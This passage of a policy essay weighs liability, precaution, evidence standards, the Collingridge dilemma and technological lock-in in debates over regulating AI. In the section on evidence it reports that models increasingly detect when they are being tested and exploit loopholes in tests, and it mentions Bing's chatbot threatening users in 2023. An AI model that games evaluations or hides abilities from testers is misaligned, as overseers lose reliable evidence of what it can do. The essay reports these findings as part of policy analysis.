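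Competition can make the problem worse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His company builds advanced AI anyway, and competition gives it a reason to. A company that stopped would lose its revenue, while everyone would share any gain in safety, which might be small if its competitors carried on.

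But not every externality justifies regulation. Inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions, so markets also produce too little useful research. Bryan and Teodoridis add that some dangers may shrink without any rule, because companies that compete to sell coding assistants have to make models that do what users ask. However, customers who intend harm will also pay for models that obey them. Bryan and Teodoridis reasonably want regulators to identify the market failure before trying to fix it.

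### When liability is enough

An externality shows that somebody should make the company take account of the harm, but a court could do that after the event. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when courts are likely to succeed. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the following year, compares the two approaches on four points:

- **Knowledge.** If the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, liability works well because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
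- **Ability to pay.** Liability is weaker if the injurer could not pay for all the harm.
- **Likelihood of a suit.** Liability is also weaker if victims may never sue, for example because they cannot tell who hurt them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike.

An example shows how much the second and third points matter. Suppose a company could spend $20 million on tests that would halve a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. The tests would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so they are worth running. But if the company has only $2 billion, a court can take no more than that. The tests would then save the company just $10 million in expected damages, which is less than they cost, so it has no financial reason to run them. If victims also have only a one-in-four chance of winning their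 case, the saving falls to $2.5 million.

Suppose a restaurant owner's AI bookkeeping assistant misreads a tax rule and leaves her with an $8,000 penalty. Liability is a better way to handle this ordinary AI harm than regulation. The company that sells the assistant knows far more than any agency about why it makes mistakes and what it would cost to fix them, and it can easily afford $8,000. The owner knows exactly what she lost, because the tax office told her, and which product caused it. She may decide that a lawyer would cost too much, but a small claims court would help with that. An agency would have to inspect hundreds of bookkeeping products to catch the few bad ones.

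An AI model might help a small group engineer a virus that kills 50,000 people. Companies have taken this risk seriously enough to act on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Such a disaster would far exceed what most developers could pay. American agencies value a statistical life at more than $10 million, so the deaths alone would be valued at over $500 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. The nuclear industry had the same problem, and Congress responded by subsidising its liability insurance.

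A successful lawsuit would also be unlikely. The victims' families probably wouldn't know that the attackers had used a model to help make the virus, and the attackers would have good reason to hide it. If the attackers had run a published model on their own computers, the developer would have no record of the conversation. Even with a record, a court might hesitate to blame the developer for someone else's deliberate crime.

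Knowledge is more evenly divided. Developers understand their models, but governments know more about biological weapons, and much of what they know is secret. This is a reason to prefer joint tests to rules that either side writes alone. The administrative cost of supervision is fairly low because only a few companies train the most capable models.

Shavell concluded that governments had, broadly, chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. His tests are useful for a new technology because people can apply them before any accident happens, for example by comparing a company's assets with the damage it might do.

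Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, was less confident that either approach would work for AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), he argued that remedies after the event may fail against a catastrophic risk because autonomous systems can act in ways their designers neither foresee nor control. He also thought advance regulation would be difficult, since a few dozen people in different countries could build AI with little equipment and without anyone noticing. This second worry now applies less to the most advanced models, which take enormous computing power to train, but it still applies to people who modify a published model. Scherer proposed that an agency certify AI systems, with limited liability for the makers of certified systems and strict liability for other makers.

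Economists have also argued that such rules could encourage innovation. Courts make mistakes, so a careful firm may still lose a lawsuit, and the fear of losing keeps some firms out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that safety standards set in advance can reduce this fear and make society better off. They argue that a firm that meets the standard should be immune from suit in some circumstances and only pay lower damages in others.

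Their argument is a good answer to the claim that early rules always suppress innovation. But it requires a regulator who can tell in advance which firms are dangerous, and advocates of laissez-faire doubt that regulators can do this. Immunity would also be risky for catastrophic harms, because a company that met the standard would have less reason to look for dangers the standard missed. Amodei's proposal to keep companies liable even when they comply avoids this problem, though it gives up some of the certainty that makes standards attractive to firms.

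### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ enormously in what they require. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but a government can still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

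The strong version of the precautionary principle requires developers to prove that a product is safe. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, came close to this position. They called for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, including inaction. His argument would apply to an AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The system might misjudge a heart attack, so the strong version forbids the hospital to use it until somebody proves it safe. But tired nurses misjudge heart attacks too, and if the system is better than they are, keeping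 it out will also kill people, so the principle forbids that as well. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice vivid new dangers and treat the existing situation as safe.

His objection is logically correct, but it is weaker against regulation as practiced. Drug regulators place the burden of proof on manufacturers and still approve drugs, because they specify which trials count as proof and accept some side effects. Nobody has yet specified an equivalent standard for general-purpose AI models. Until somebody does, requiring developers to prove their models safe could amount to a ban.

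Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes. When an outcome could be catastrophic and regulators cannot estimate its probability, he thinks they may reasonably choose the policy whose worst result is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Applied to everything, maximin would absurdly forbid even crossing a road, so Sunstein limits it to catastrophes with unknown odds and insists that regulators still consider the cost of precautions. For irreversible harms, he also relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives, though irreversibility alone is a weak reason for precaution because every death is irreversible.

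Bronwyn Howell treats the uncertainty about AI as a reason to wait. Under Sunstein's narrower principle, the same uncertainty is a reason for protection if the worst case is catastrophic. Adam Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm is narrower than Sunstein's, because he also requires that the harm be highly probable.

Maximin gives a clear answer only when one option's worst case is clearly worse than the other's. If a three-month test delays a useful product and skipping it risks an epidemic, maximin favors the test. But someone who believes that the delay could hand China a decisive military advantage sees a possible catastrophe either way, and has to decide which is worse before applying maximin. The principle therefore justifies modest precautions better than long moratoriums.

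### How much evidence is enough

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, calls the problem of acting on poor information the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI's abilities improved suddenly.

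In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma a little differently, warning that acting too early can mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting can leave society vulnerable. The concern in the earlier edition was that a measure might fail, and the later one adds that a failed measure might be hard to remove. Neither edition recommends a particular policy.

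The practical dispute began in California in 2024, when the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Days before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, a group of prominent computer scientists and policy scholars, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, called for a different approach in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argue that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law written without understanding the risk may do more harm than good.

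They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, restricting it protects nobody. They also propose a blueprint that pairs possible findings, such as a specific dangerous ability, with suitable responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could then still agree on what to do if it does.

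Critics suspected that the call for evidence was mostly a way to oppose SB 1047. The newsletter Transformer observed that many of the people calling for evidence doubted catastrophic risk altogether. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the most detailed reply, argues that demanding strong evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it.

They argue partly that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about whether a model insults a minority group than about subtler biases in how it describes people. And a system can look safe until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart shortly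 after launch in 1986, and that record helped make engineers too ready to dismiss warnings.

The law can discourage companies from gathering evidence. Casper and colleagues cite legal guidance that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because a jury may later see an engineer's email about a design flaw. This is a serious problem for relying on liability alone. Shavell's first test favours liability when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, but the threat of a lawsuit can make a company prefer not to know. Companies would no longer have that choice if the law required them to document risks.

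Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of a certain kind of model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess and report a model's risks. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. Of 15 process measures they examined in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

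Casper and colleagues' case is weaker when they compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Tobacco companies demanded more proof while hiding proof they already had. An academic who asks for better studies of AI is doing something quite different, even if some of the wording is the same. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 signatories had industry ties not disclosed in the document. The omission was a real lapse, and a later version included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the omission does not show that the proposal was wrong.

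They are also too quick to call the cost of process rules "practically negligible". A company with 20 employees would notice the cost of a third-party audit, and information from process rules may well lead to stricter laws later. On stricter laws, they reply that voters and legislators would still have to be persuaded by the information, which is how a democracy should work.

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, reports of harmful incidents and perhaps a register of capable models. The camps differ mainly over whether governments should require these measures now or study them further. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on which policies count as "highly committal". A duty to report accidents hardly counts, but a licensing system surely does, since companies and officials would organise themselves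 around it.

Waiting for evidence makes most sense if the evidence will improve, and evidence about AI may not. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to detect when someone is testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If they are right, a regulator who waits five years could have more data but less reliable evidence of what the newest models can do.

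### Early windows in the California Report

After his veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader view of evidence than the 2024 proposal that Bommasani and Li had signed. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. It points out that people can predict the terrible damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

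The California report cites a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute as an example of a forecast that deserved attention. The study predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could rise by 25% by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps, but energy companies continued to stress uncertainty in public. The report concludes that governments should use companies' expertise but have outsiders check their claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify". It does not assume that AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco firms.

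The report also warns that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Its main example is the internet, which was designed for a small community whose members trusted each other. By 1976, researchers had documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year and were suggesting ways to improve security. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and disabled or infected 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and the report argues that commercial growth then locked them in.

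Their account shows convincingly that punishing one offender did not repair the network, but it is less convincing about what an early rule would have achieved. They acknowledge that the open design that made the internet insecure also helped it grow, but they do not estimate how much stricter security would have slowed that growth. Their damage figures are also hard to reconcile. They put the annual cost to the United States at millions of dollars and consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which for the American economy would be hundreds of billions.

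Bommasani and colleagues are unsure whether predictions of extreme risks from AI are right, but they argue that if they are, inaction now would have extremely serious consequences. They endorse no particular bill. Their recommendations, which include public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation, would be useful even if delay did not make regulation harder, because California would learn about the risks sooner. A more restrictive law would need stronger evidence that delay does make regulation harder.

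### Harms without limit and benefits forgone

Advocates of laissez-faire object to regulating speculative harms because critics can always imagine a worse one, and no test can prove that a model will never cause it. If a large enough disaster justifies action however unlikely it is, they argue, it can justify almost any rule. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from advanced AI are meaningless because no past data exist to check them against. Their argument applies to Amodei's estimate of one in four.

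The lack of data is equally a reason to doubt a confident claim that the risk is tiny. Still, regulators need to separate serious possibilities from inventions. They could ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen and for test results showing that models have, or are close to having, the abilities it requires. The fear of biological weapons meets this standard fairly well, while the prediction that AI will gradually make human life meaningless does not, at least for now. A drawback is that the standard would also exclude a real danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

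Advocates also object that precaution ignores the benefits people lose. Studies of app stores, French companies and medical devices have measured such losses. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a less obvious loss, which occurs when a precaution blocks the remedy for the danger it addresses. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to control and interpret, so limiting model size could make AI less safe.

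Nuclear power is their historical example. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The industry settled on light water reactors, although even then few considered them the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

These are good reasons to weigh the downsides of precaution, and the weak version of the principle already does so by asking for cost-effective measures. They are also much stronger objections to some rules than to others. A ban gives up a model's benefits entirely, while a three-month test delays them. That delay matters a great deal to a patient with only three months to live, but much less to most users. The Atomic Energy Commission did its damage by deciding which designs engineers could build. If it had instead required every design to pass the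 same safety tests and publish the results, it would have learned more about the alternatives rather than excluding them.

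## The Collingridge dilemma and the argument against deferral

David Collingridge of Aston University studied why societies find it hard to change course on technologies that turn out badly. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects are or will be and be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold together, because once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Writers on technology policy now call the early lack of knowledge the information problem and the later loss of control the power problem.

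Collingridge's main example was the car, according to Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on the air or on social life. By 1980 the effects were obvious, but it was hard to do much about them. A British Royal Commission did study the risks of cars in 1906, but its chief worry was the dust they threw up, according to Chesterman in *When to Regulate AI*. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

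### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge argued that people make decisions about new technology under ignorance. They cannot list all the possible outcomes, and neither can people facing what Bronwyn Howell calls uncertainty. Howell usually advises waiting for more information, but Collingridge wanted people to choose differently.

Collingridge took his approach from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true but can discover that it is false. Collingridge thought that nobody can show in advance that a policy decision is right either, so a sensible government prefers decisions that are highly "corrigible". A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and the remedy is also quick and cheap. (AI safety researchers now use the word for AI systems that let people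 correct them.) He regarded choosing corrigible decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping options open.

Genus and Stirling list the features Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear a shortage build enough power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecast comes true and the planners never find out that they could have built less.

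Corrigibility usually costs money. Suppose a city wants an AI system to screen benefit claims. It can pay $40 million now for ten years of service, or $5 million a year, for a total of $50 million. If the city discovers after two years that the system rejects people who qualify, it can cancel the yearly contract after spending $10 million, whereas it would already have spent $40 million on the ten-year contract. On average, the yearly contract is cheaper only if the chance of such a failure is above one in four.

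The city therefore needs a rough idea of that chance. Croy's main objection is that Collingridge denied anyone can make reliable predictions about a young technology, but without some prediction nobody can tell how much corrigibility is worth having. Croy adds that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He would settle for some corrigible options among those that people develop.

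Croy is right that flexibility isn't always worth the sacrifices it requires. But judging how flexible something is takes much less foresight than predicting the harm it will do. The city can check how long a contract lasts before signing it, and an AI company knows before publishing a model's weights that it can never take them back, whatever people do with them.

### Corrigibility and precaution

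Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma is corrigibility, which depends on how easily people could reverse a decision. Many people treat the dilemma as an argument for the precautionary principle, which depends instead on how serious a harm might be. Suppose a company offers a new medical chatbot to 1,000 volunteers from its own servers. The chatbot may well give some bad advice, but the company can withdraw it within the hour, so the trial is fairly corrigible. A single AI system that runs every hospital's records might have a better safety record and still fail Collingridge's test, because no hospital could work without it.

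The strong version of the precautionary principle also requires developers to prove that a product is safe, and Collingridge did not believe anyone could prove that a decision was right. But his own test could be just as restrictive. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) warn in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that taking his criteria seriously might stop the development of new technologies altogether.

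Flexibility also helps little when the danger comes from what a technology can do. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects today's data. Making the computers adaptable would not remove that ability. She also points out that engineers designing a flexible technology have to foresee which problems it may need to adapt to, so they still face the information problem.

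### From the dilemma to an argument against deferral

The Collingridge dilemma counts against early rules as much as late ones, so on its own it gives no reason to prefer regulating early. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that advocates of deregulation overlook the dilemma, and they present the EU's AI Act as a way to act in time. But the sentence they quote from Collingridge begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", which is almost exactly Howell's argument for waiting.

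An argument against deferral needs four further premises:

1. Control over a technology declines as more people adopt it.
2. Control declines faster than useful knowledge grows.
3. Some early measures work even though regulators do not know which harms to expect.
4. Mistakes in early regulation are easier to undo than mistakes in a mature technology.

If all four are true of a particular technology and rule, a government that waits will probably lose more than it gains, but none of them is true of every technology.

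### Does adoption weaken control?

The best evidence that a technology can still be controlled after it is widely adopted comes from environmental law. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of regulation in the United States and other industrial democracies and finds that regulation usually lags behind and then catches up. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before they had to clean up the exhaust. Campaigners often lose the first fights over a pollutant, but as the pollution grows and engineers improve the controls, opponents find it harder to argue that the problem is trivial or impossible to fix. Coal power was deeply entrenched, yet the estimated number of Americans it killed each year fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

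Aviation is another example. Eguiluz and colleagues report that in 1959 an air passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years in the United States or the EU. They credit increasingly strict regulation, although better engines must have helped too. The example offers little support for the case against delay, because Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, decades after airlines began carrying passengers.

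These successes have limits. Regulators mostly made people use an established technology more cleanly or safely, which is easier than getting them to give it up. Many people died before regulators imposed the controls. The law review article acknowledges that catching up works only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible in the meantime.

Control may also be weaker at the start than Collingridge supposed. Liebert and Schmidt observe that he assumed governments can steer research much more easily than markets. But a government facing a new technology may have no agency, no legal authority and few voters who care. California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, when changing a model was technically easy. Adoption tends to make change more expensive, for reasons such as retraining and linked systems, but it can also make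 change politically easier.

### Does knowledge arrive in time?

Regulators can safely wait if they will learn what they need to know while change is still easy. Collingridge's theory does not establish whether they will, partly because, as Liebert and Schmidt note, he was vague about when "early" ends. Croy thinks many technologies are intermediate cases, where people can reliably predict some of the effects. The electric car was new in 1990, but engineers could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908.

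A new technology may also do harm in a familiar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". We can predict roughly how much electricity a new AI model's data centre will use, and what the power station will emit, without understanding the model. Harms are hard to predict when they work in a way nobody has seen before. Companies sold chlorofluorocarbons as harmless until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Harms are also hard to predict when they depend on how people respond to a technology, like the effects of smartphones on teenagers' social lives. The article puts AI in a third difficult group, technologies so loosely defined that people argue about the name instead of particular risks. It predates today's chatbots, but this still fairly describes many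 debates about AI.

Knowledge may come late for political reasons too. Collingridge worried that experts who depend on an industry would be slow to find fault with it, and that a few of them could dominate a field. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

This premise conflicts with the claim that some early measures work even when regulators know little about the harm. The harder a harm is to foresee, the more likely it is that evidence will arrive too late, but the harder it also is to design an early rule against it. The argument against deferral is therefore strongest for dangers that regulators cannot yet measure but understand well enough to choose a precaution.

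### When late action achieves less

Complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact, offers a different reason to think that knowledge may come too late. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI has several properties of such systems. Its inputs grow fast, with the computing power used to train models increasing four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. New abilities can appear without warning. In 2020 GPT-3, which resembled earlier language models but was much larger, proved able to learn a new task from a few examples. Failures can also spread from a model to the systems connected to it.

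Suppose a flawed stock-trading tool has 1,000 users and the number doubles every month. A regulator who investigates for six months will understand the flaw much better, but the tool will then have 64,000 users. If those users have all sold at once and caused a crash, banning the tool will not recover the money. Collingridge thought that late control costs more. Kolt and colleagues add that it may also achieve less, so the case for a strong measure can weaken even as the evidence of danger improves. A regulator who waits for good enough evidence could then find that the measure is no longer worth its cost.

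This argument is persuasive for harms that spread by themselves, such as a computer worm or a market panic, but much less so for harms that happen one at a time. If a hiring model discriminates against older applicants, a rule adopted in the fifth year still protects everyone who applies afterward. Kolt and colleagues also accept that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks. If AI responds unpredictably to small changes, it may also respond unpredictably to regulation. Partly for that reason, Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early but keep adjusting the rules as information comes in.

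### Measures that work without foresight

Nuclear power is a surprisingly good example of control under ignorance. Collingridge saw it as one of the clearest cases of his dilemma, yet the UCLA article counts it as a success for safety. Engineers could not foresee every way a reactor might fail, so they added several layers of protection, each able to stop an accident that got past the others. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. At Fukushima in 2011, the evacuation killed about 50 people, but projected deaths from radiation round to zero. Chernobyl, where reckless operators ran a dangerous design, killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and forecasts put later cancer deaths at about 4,000.

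The article admits that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters. A good safety record also addresses only part of Collingridge's criticism. He objected to nuclear power partly because reactors are large, expensive and slow to build, so a country could regret building one even if it were perfectly safe.

Layers of protection worked for nuclear reactors because there were few of them, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Training the most advanced AI models is similar in that only a few companies do it. Without predicting exactly what might go wrong, lawmakers could require these companies to test models, release them in stages and keep the ability to shut them down. But millions of people use the models in their own ways, and strict rules have powerful opponents.

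In the 1970s, scientists also suspended some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. This may show that the precautions were sensible, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that the scientists may simply have been lucky. The pause was easier to arrange because governments paid for much of the research and the scientists knew each other, whereas private companies pay for most advanced AI research and compete to finish it first.

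The process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, such as duties to assess and report risks, require the least foresight. This premise is therefore quite plausible for reporting, testing and the ability to shut a system down, but doubtful for detailed rules about particular uses.

### Are rules easier to undo than technology?

Some rules are very easy to undo. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even a bad rule would do limited damage if it were revoked that quickly. But Trump did not have to show that the order had failed, so a government can abandon this kind of rule just as easily when it is working.

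Kolt and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although EU officials can update some parts of it without a new law. The EU nevertheless amended it in July 2026, postponing its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act had been in force for less than two years, but those duties had not yet begun. Legislators might find it harder to change them once companies have hired staff and redesigned products to comply.

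Other regulatory mistakes have lasted much longer. The Supreme Court took 35 years to narrow the American law against hacking. The effects of the Atomic Energy Commission's preference for "proven" reactors were harder to undo, because it helped the industry settle on one design. Repealing the rule later could not make up for decades of missed research on the alternatives.

This premise depends mostly on how legislators write the rule. A reporting duty that expires after three years is easier to undo than the release of a model, but a licensing system that decides which designs companies may build could be just as hard to undo as the technology. Collingridge's preference for flexibility also counts against government support for favoured technologies, such as subsidies and tax breaks.

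### The pacing problem and Thierer's reply

People often confuse the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. Larry Downes described the pacing problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), arguing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, connects the two ideas. Adam Thierer considers the dilemma little more than a restatement of the pacing problem.

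But the pacing problem and the power problem can each occur without the other. A large dam changes so slowly that any legislature could keep up with it, yet once the valley is under water and farms downstream rely on the reservoir, the decision to build it is hard to reverse. By contrast, a company may update a chatbot on its own servers every few weeks, too often for legislators to follow, but can also change it overnight if a court orders it to. Faster agencies and more adaptable laws would help with the pacing problem, while addressing the power problem requires technologies that people can still change.

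Thierer's main reply is that the argument for early control relies on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He thinks history refutes the strict version of this view, because people shape technologies as well as adapt to them. He expects societies to "muddle through" with AI as they have with earlier inventions. He also complains that scholars who want to control technology early seldom explain how.

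The charge of determinism is partly right. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology, as Collingridge describes it, to a train on a track, and call this a kind of determinism. But Collingridge said that late control was expensive, slow and sometimes impossible, not that it always failed, and his remedy assumes that people can choose which technologies to build. The argument against deferral doesn't require late control ever to be impossible, since waiting can be a mistake even if it only makes a remedy ten times more expensive.

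Thierer and Collingridge also have more in common than this dispute suggests. Collingridge drew heavily on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* defended small steps and constant adjustment over grand plans. Unlike Thierer, Collingridge thought societies could muddle through only if mistakes did little damage and the people affected had some power. Genus and Stirling quote a later book in which he wanted interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", which permissionless innovation gives to nobody.

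Adaptation is also less reassuring than Thierer suggests. People adapted to the car by moving to suburbs where they needed one. They coped well, but their adaptation is a large part of why cars became so hard to restrict.

### Later revisions of the dilemma

Liebert and Schmidt trace Collingridge's dilemma to three assumptions: that a technology passes from an early stage to a late one, that the relevant knowledge is mainly about consequences, and that power lies with people outside the laboratory, such as politicians. They doubt all three, because much modern science has practical goals from the start, so outsiders can debate what researchers are trying to do before anyone knows the consequences. For example, if a company sets out to build a chatbot for lonely teenagers, people can assess that purpose before the first user signs up. This makes the information problem less severe, but good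 intentions are a poor guide to side effects, as with the early internet, which was insecure even though its engineers did not intend it to be.

Genus and Stirling accept more of Collingridge's theory but think his followers have neglected its political side. They want people to judge a technology by qualities that are visible now, including openness, diversity and reversibility, and to hold its promoters to account for them. They criticise Collingridge for never explaining who counts as an affected person or how they would gain influence over companies and officials. They concede that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which may need fast, large-scale action. The same difficulty would arise with AI if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly.

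The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek revise the dilemma in *Ethics from Within* (2019), arguing that a technology can change the values people use to judge it. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, and found people working out new ideas of what privacy means. If a government waits ten years to see whether such glasses harm privacy, people may by then expect less privacy. A survey that finds few complaints could mean either that the fears were exaggerated or that people have given up something they used to value.

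De Jong suggests asking different questions as a technology matures. While it is still mostly a set of promises, she would study who is making them, what they take for granted and who will have to live with the results. Detailed assessments of consequences would come later, when there is something to measure. This sensibly avoids wild speculation, but nobody can learn from a company's promises whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, because that requires testing the model.

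## How a technology becomes hard to change

The argument against delaying regulation assumes that a technology becomes harder to control as more people adopt it. This can happen for several reasons, some of which apply to AI more than others. Economists use the term "lock-in" for entrenchment so strong that users stay with a technology even though a better alternative exists.

### Network effects and Arthur's model

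A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Programmers who choose a popular AI coding assistant, for example, find more add-ons for it and more colleagues who can help when it goes wrong. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) showed how an advantage like this can turn a small early lead into a permanent one. He imagined people who arrive one at a time, choose between two new technologies and keep the one they chose.

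Suppose the technologies are two coding assistants, A and B, and half of all programmers prefer each. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces payoffs from a later version of the model. A programmer who prefers B gets:

- 8 + 0.1 × (users of A) from choosing A;
- 10 + 0.1 × (users of B) from choosing B.

A programmer who prefers A starts with 10 points for A and 8 for B, and one who prefers B starts with the reverse. If A has 50 users and B has 40, someone who prefers B gets 13 points from A and 14 from B, so she chooses B. If A has 70 users and B still has 40, A gives her 15, so she chooses A even though she prefers B. A lead of 20 users exactly offsets her two-point preference for B. Once A's lead exceeds 20, every newcomer chooses A and the lead keeps growing.

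Even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which programmers happen to arrive. A's lead rises by one when a programmer who prefers A arrives and falls by one when a programmer who prefers B does, like the running score in a coin-tossing game. Eventually either A or B leads by more than 20, on average after about 440 arrivals.

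The model also shows why late intervention is expensive. To get a programmer who prefers B to choose it, a government must pay her slightly more than 0.1 × A's lead − 2. That amount is 8 when A leads by 100 users and 48 when it leads by 500, but she needs no payment when the lead is below 20. Paying only programmers who prefer B would, on average, stop the lead from growing but not shrink it, because those who prefer A would keep choosing A. To shrink a lead of 100, the government would also have to pay some of them slightly more than 12 each. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, but he warned that officials may not know which technology will turn out better.

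Lock-in does little harm in this example because each assistant suits half of the programmers. In another version of the model, A is worth 10 + 0.1 × (users of A) to everyone, and B is worth 4 + 0.3 × (users of B). The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever chooses B. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if the same 90 people had chosen it.

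Arthur's model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Its adopters never switch technologies, but a programmer can cancel a subscription at the end of the month. It excludes owners who could cut prices, whereas an AI company with patient investors can sell below cost until it catches up. Arthur also noted that both technologies may survive if the benefit of extra users levels off. His model therefore fits shared habits and open standards, which nobody owns, better than it fits competition between chatbots.

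### The dispute over QWERTY

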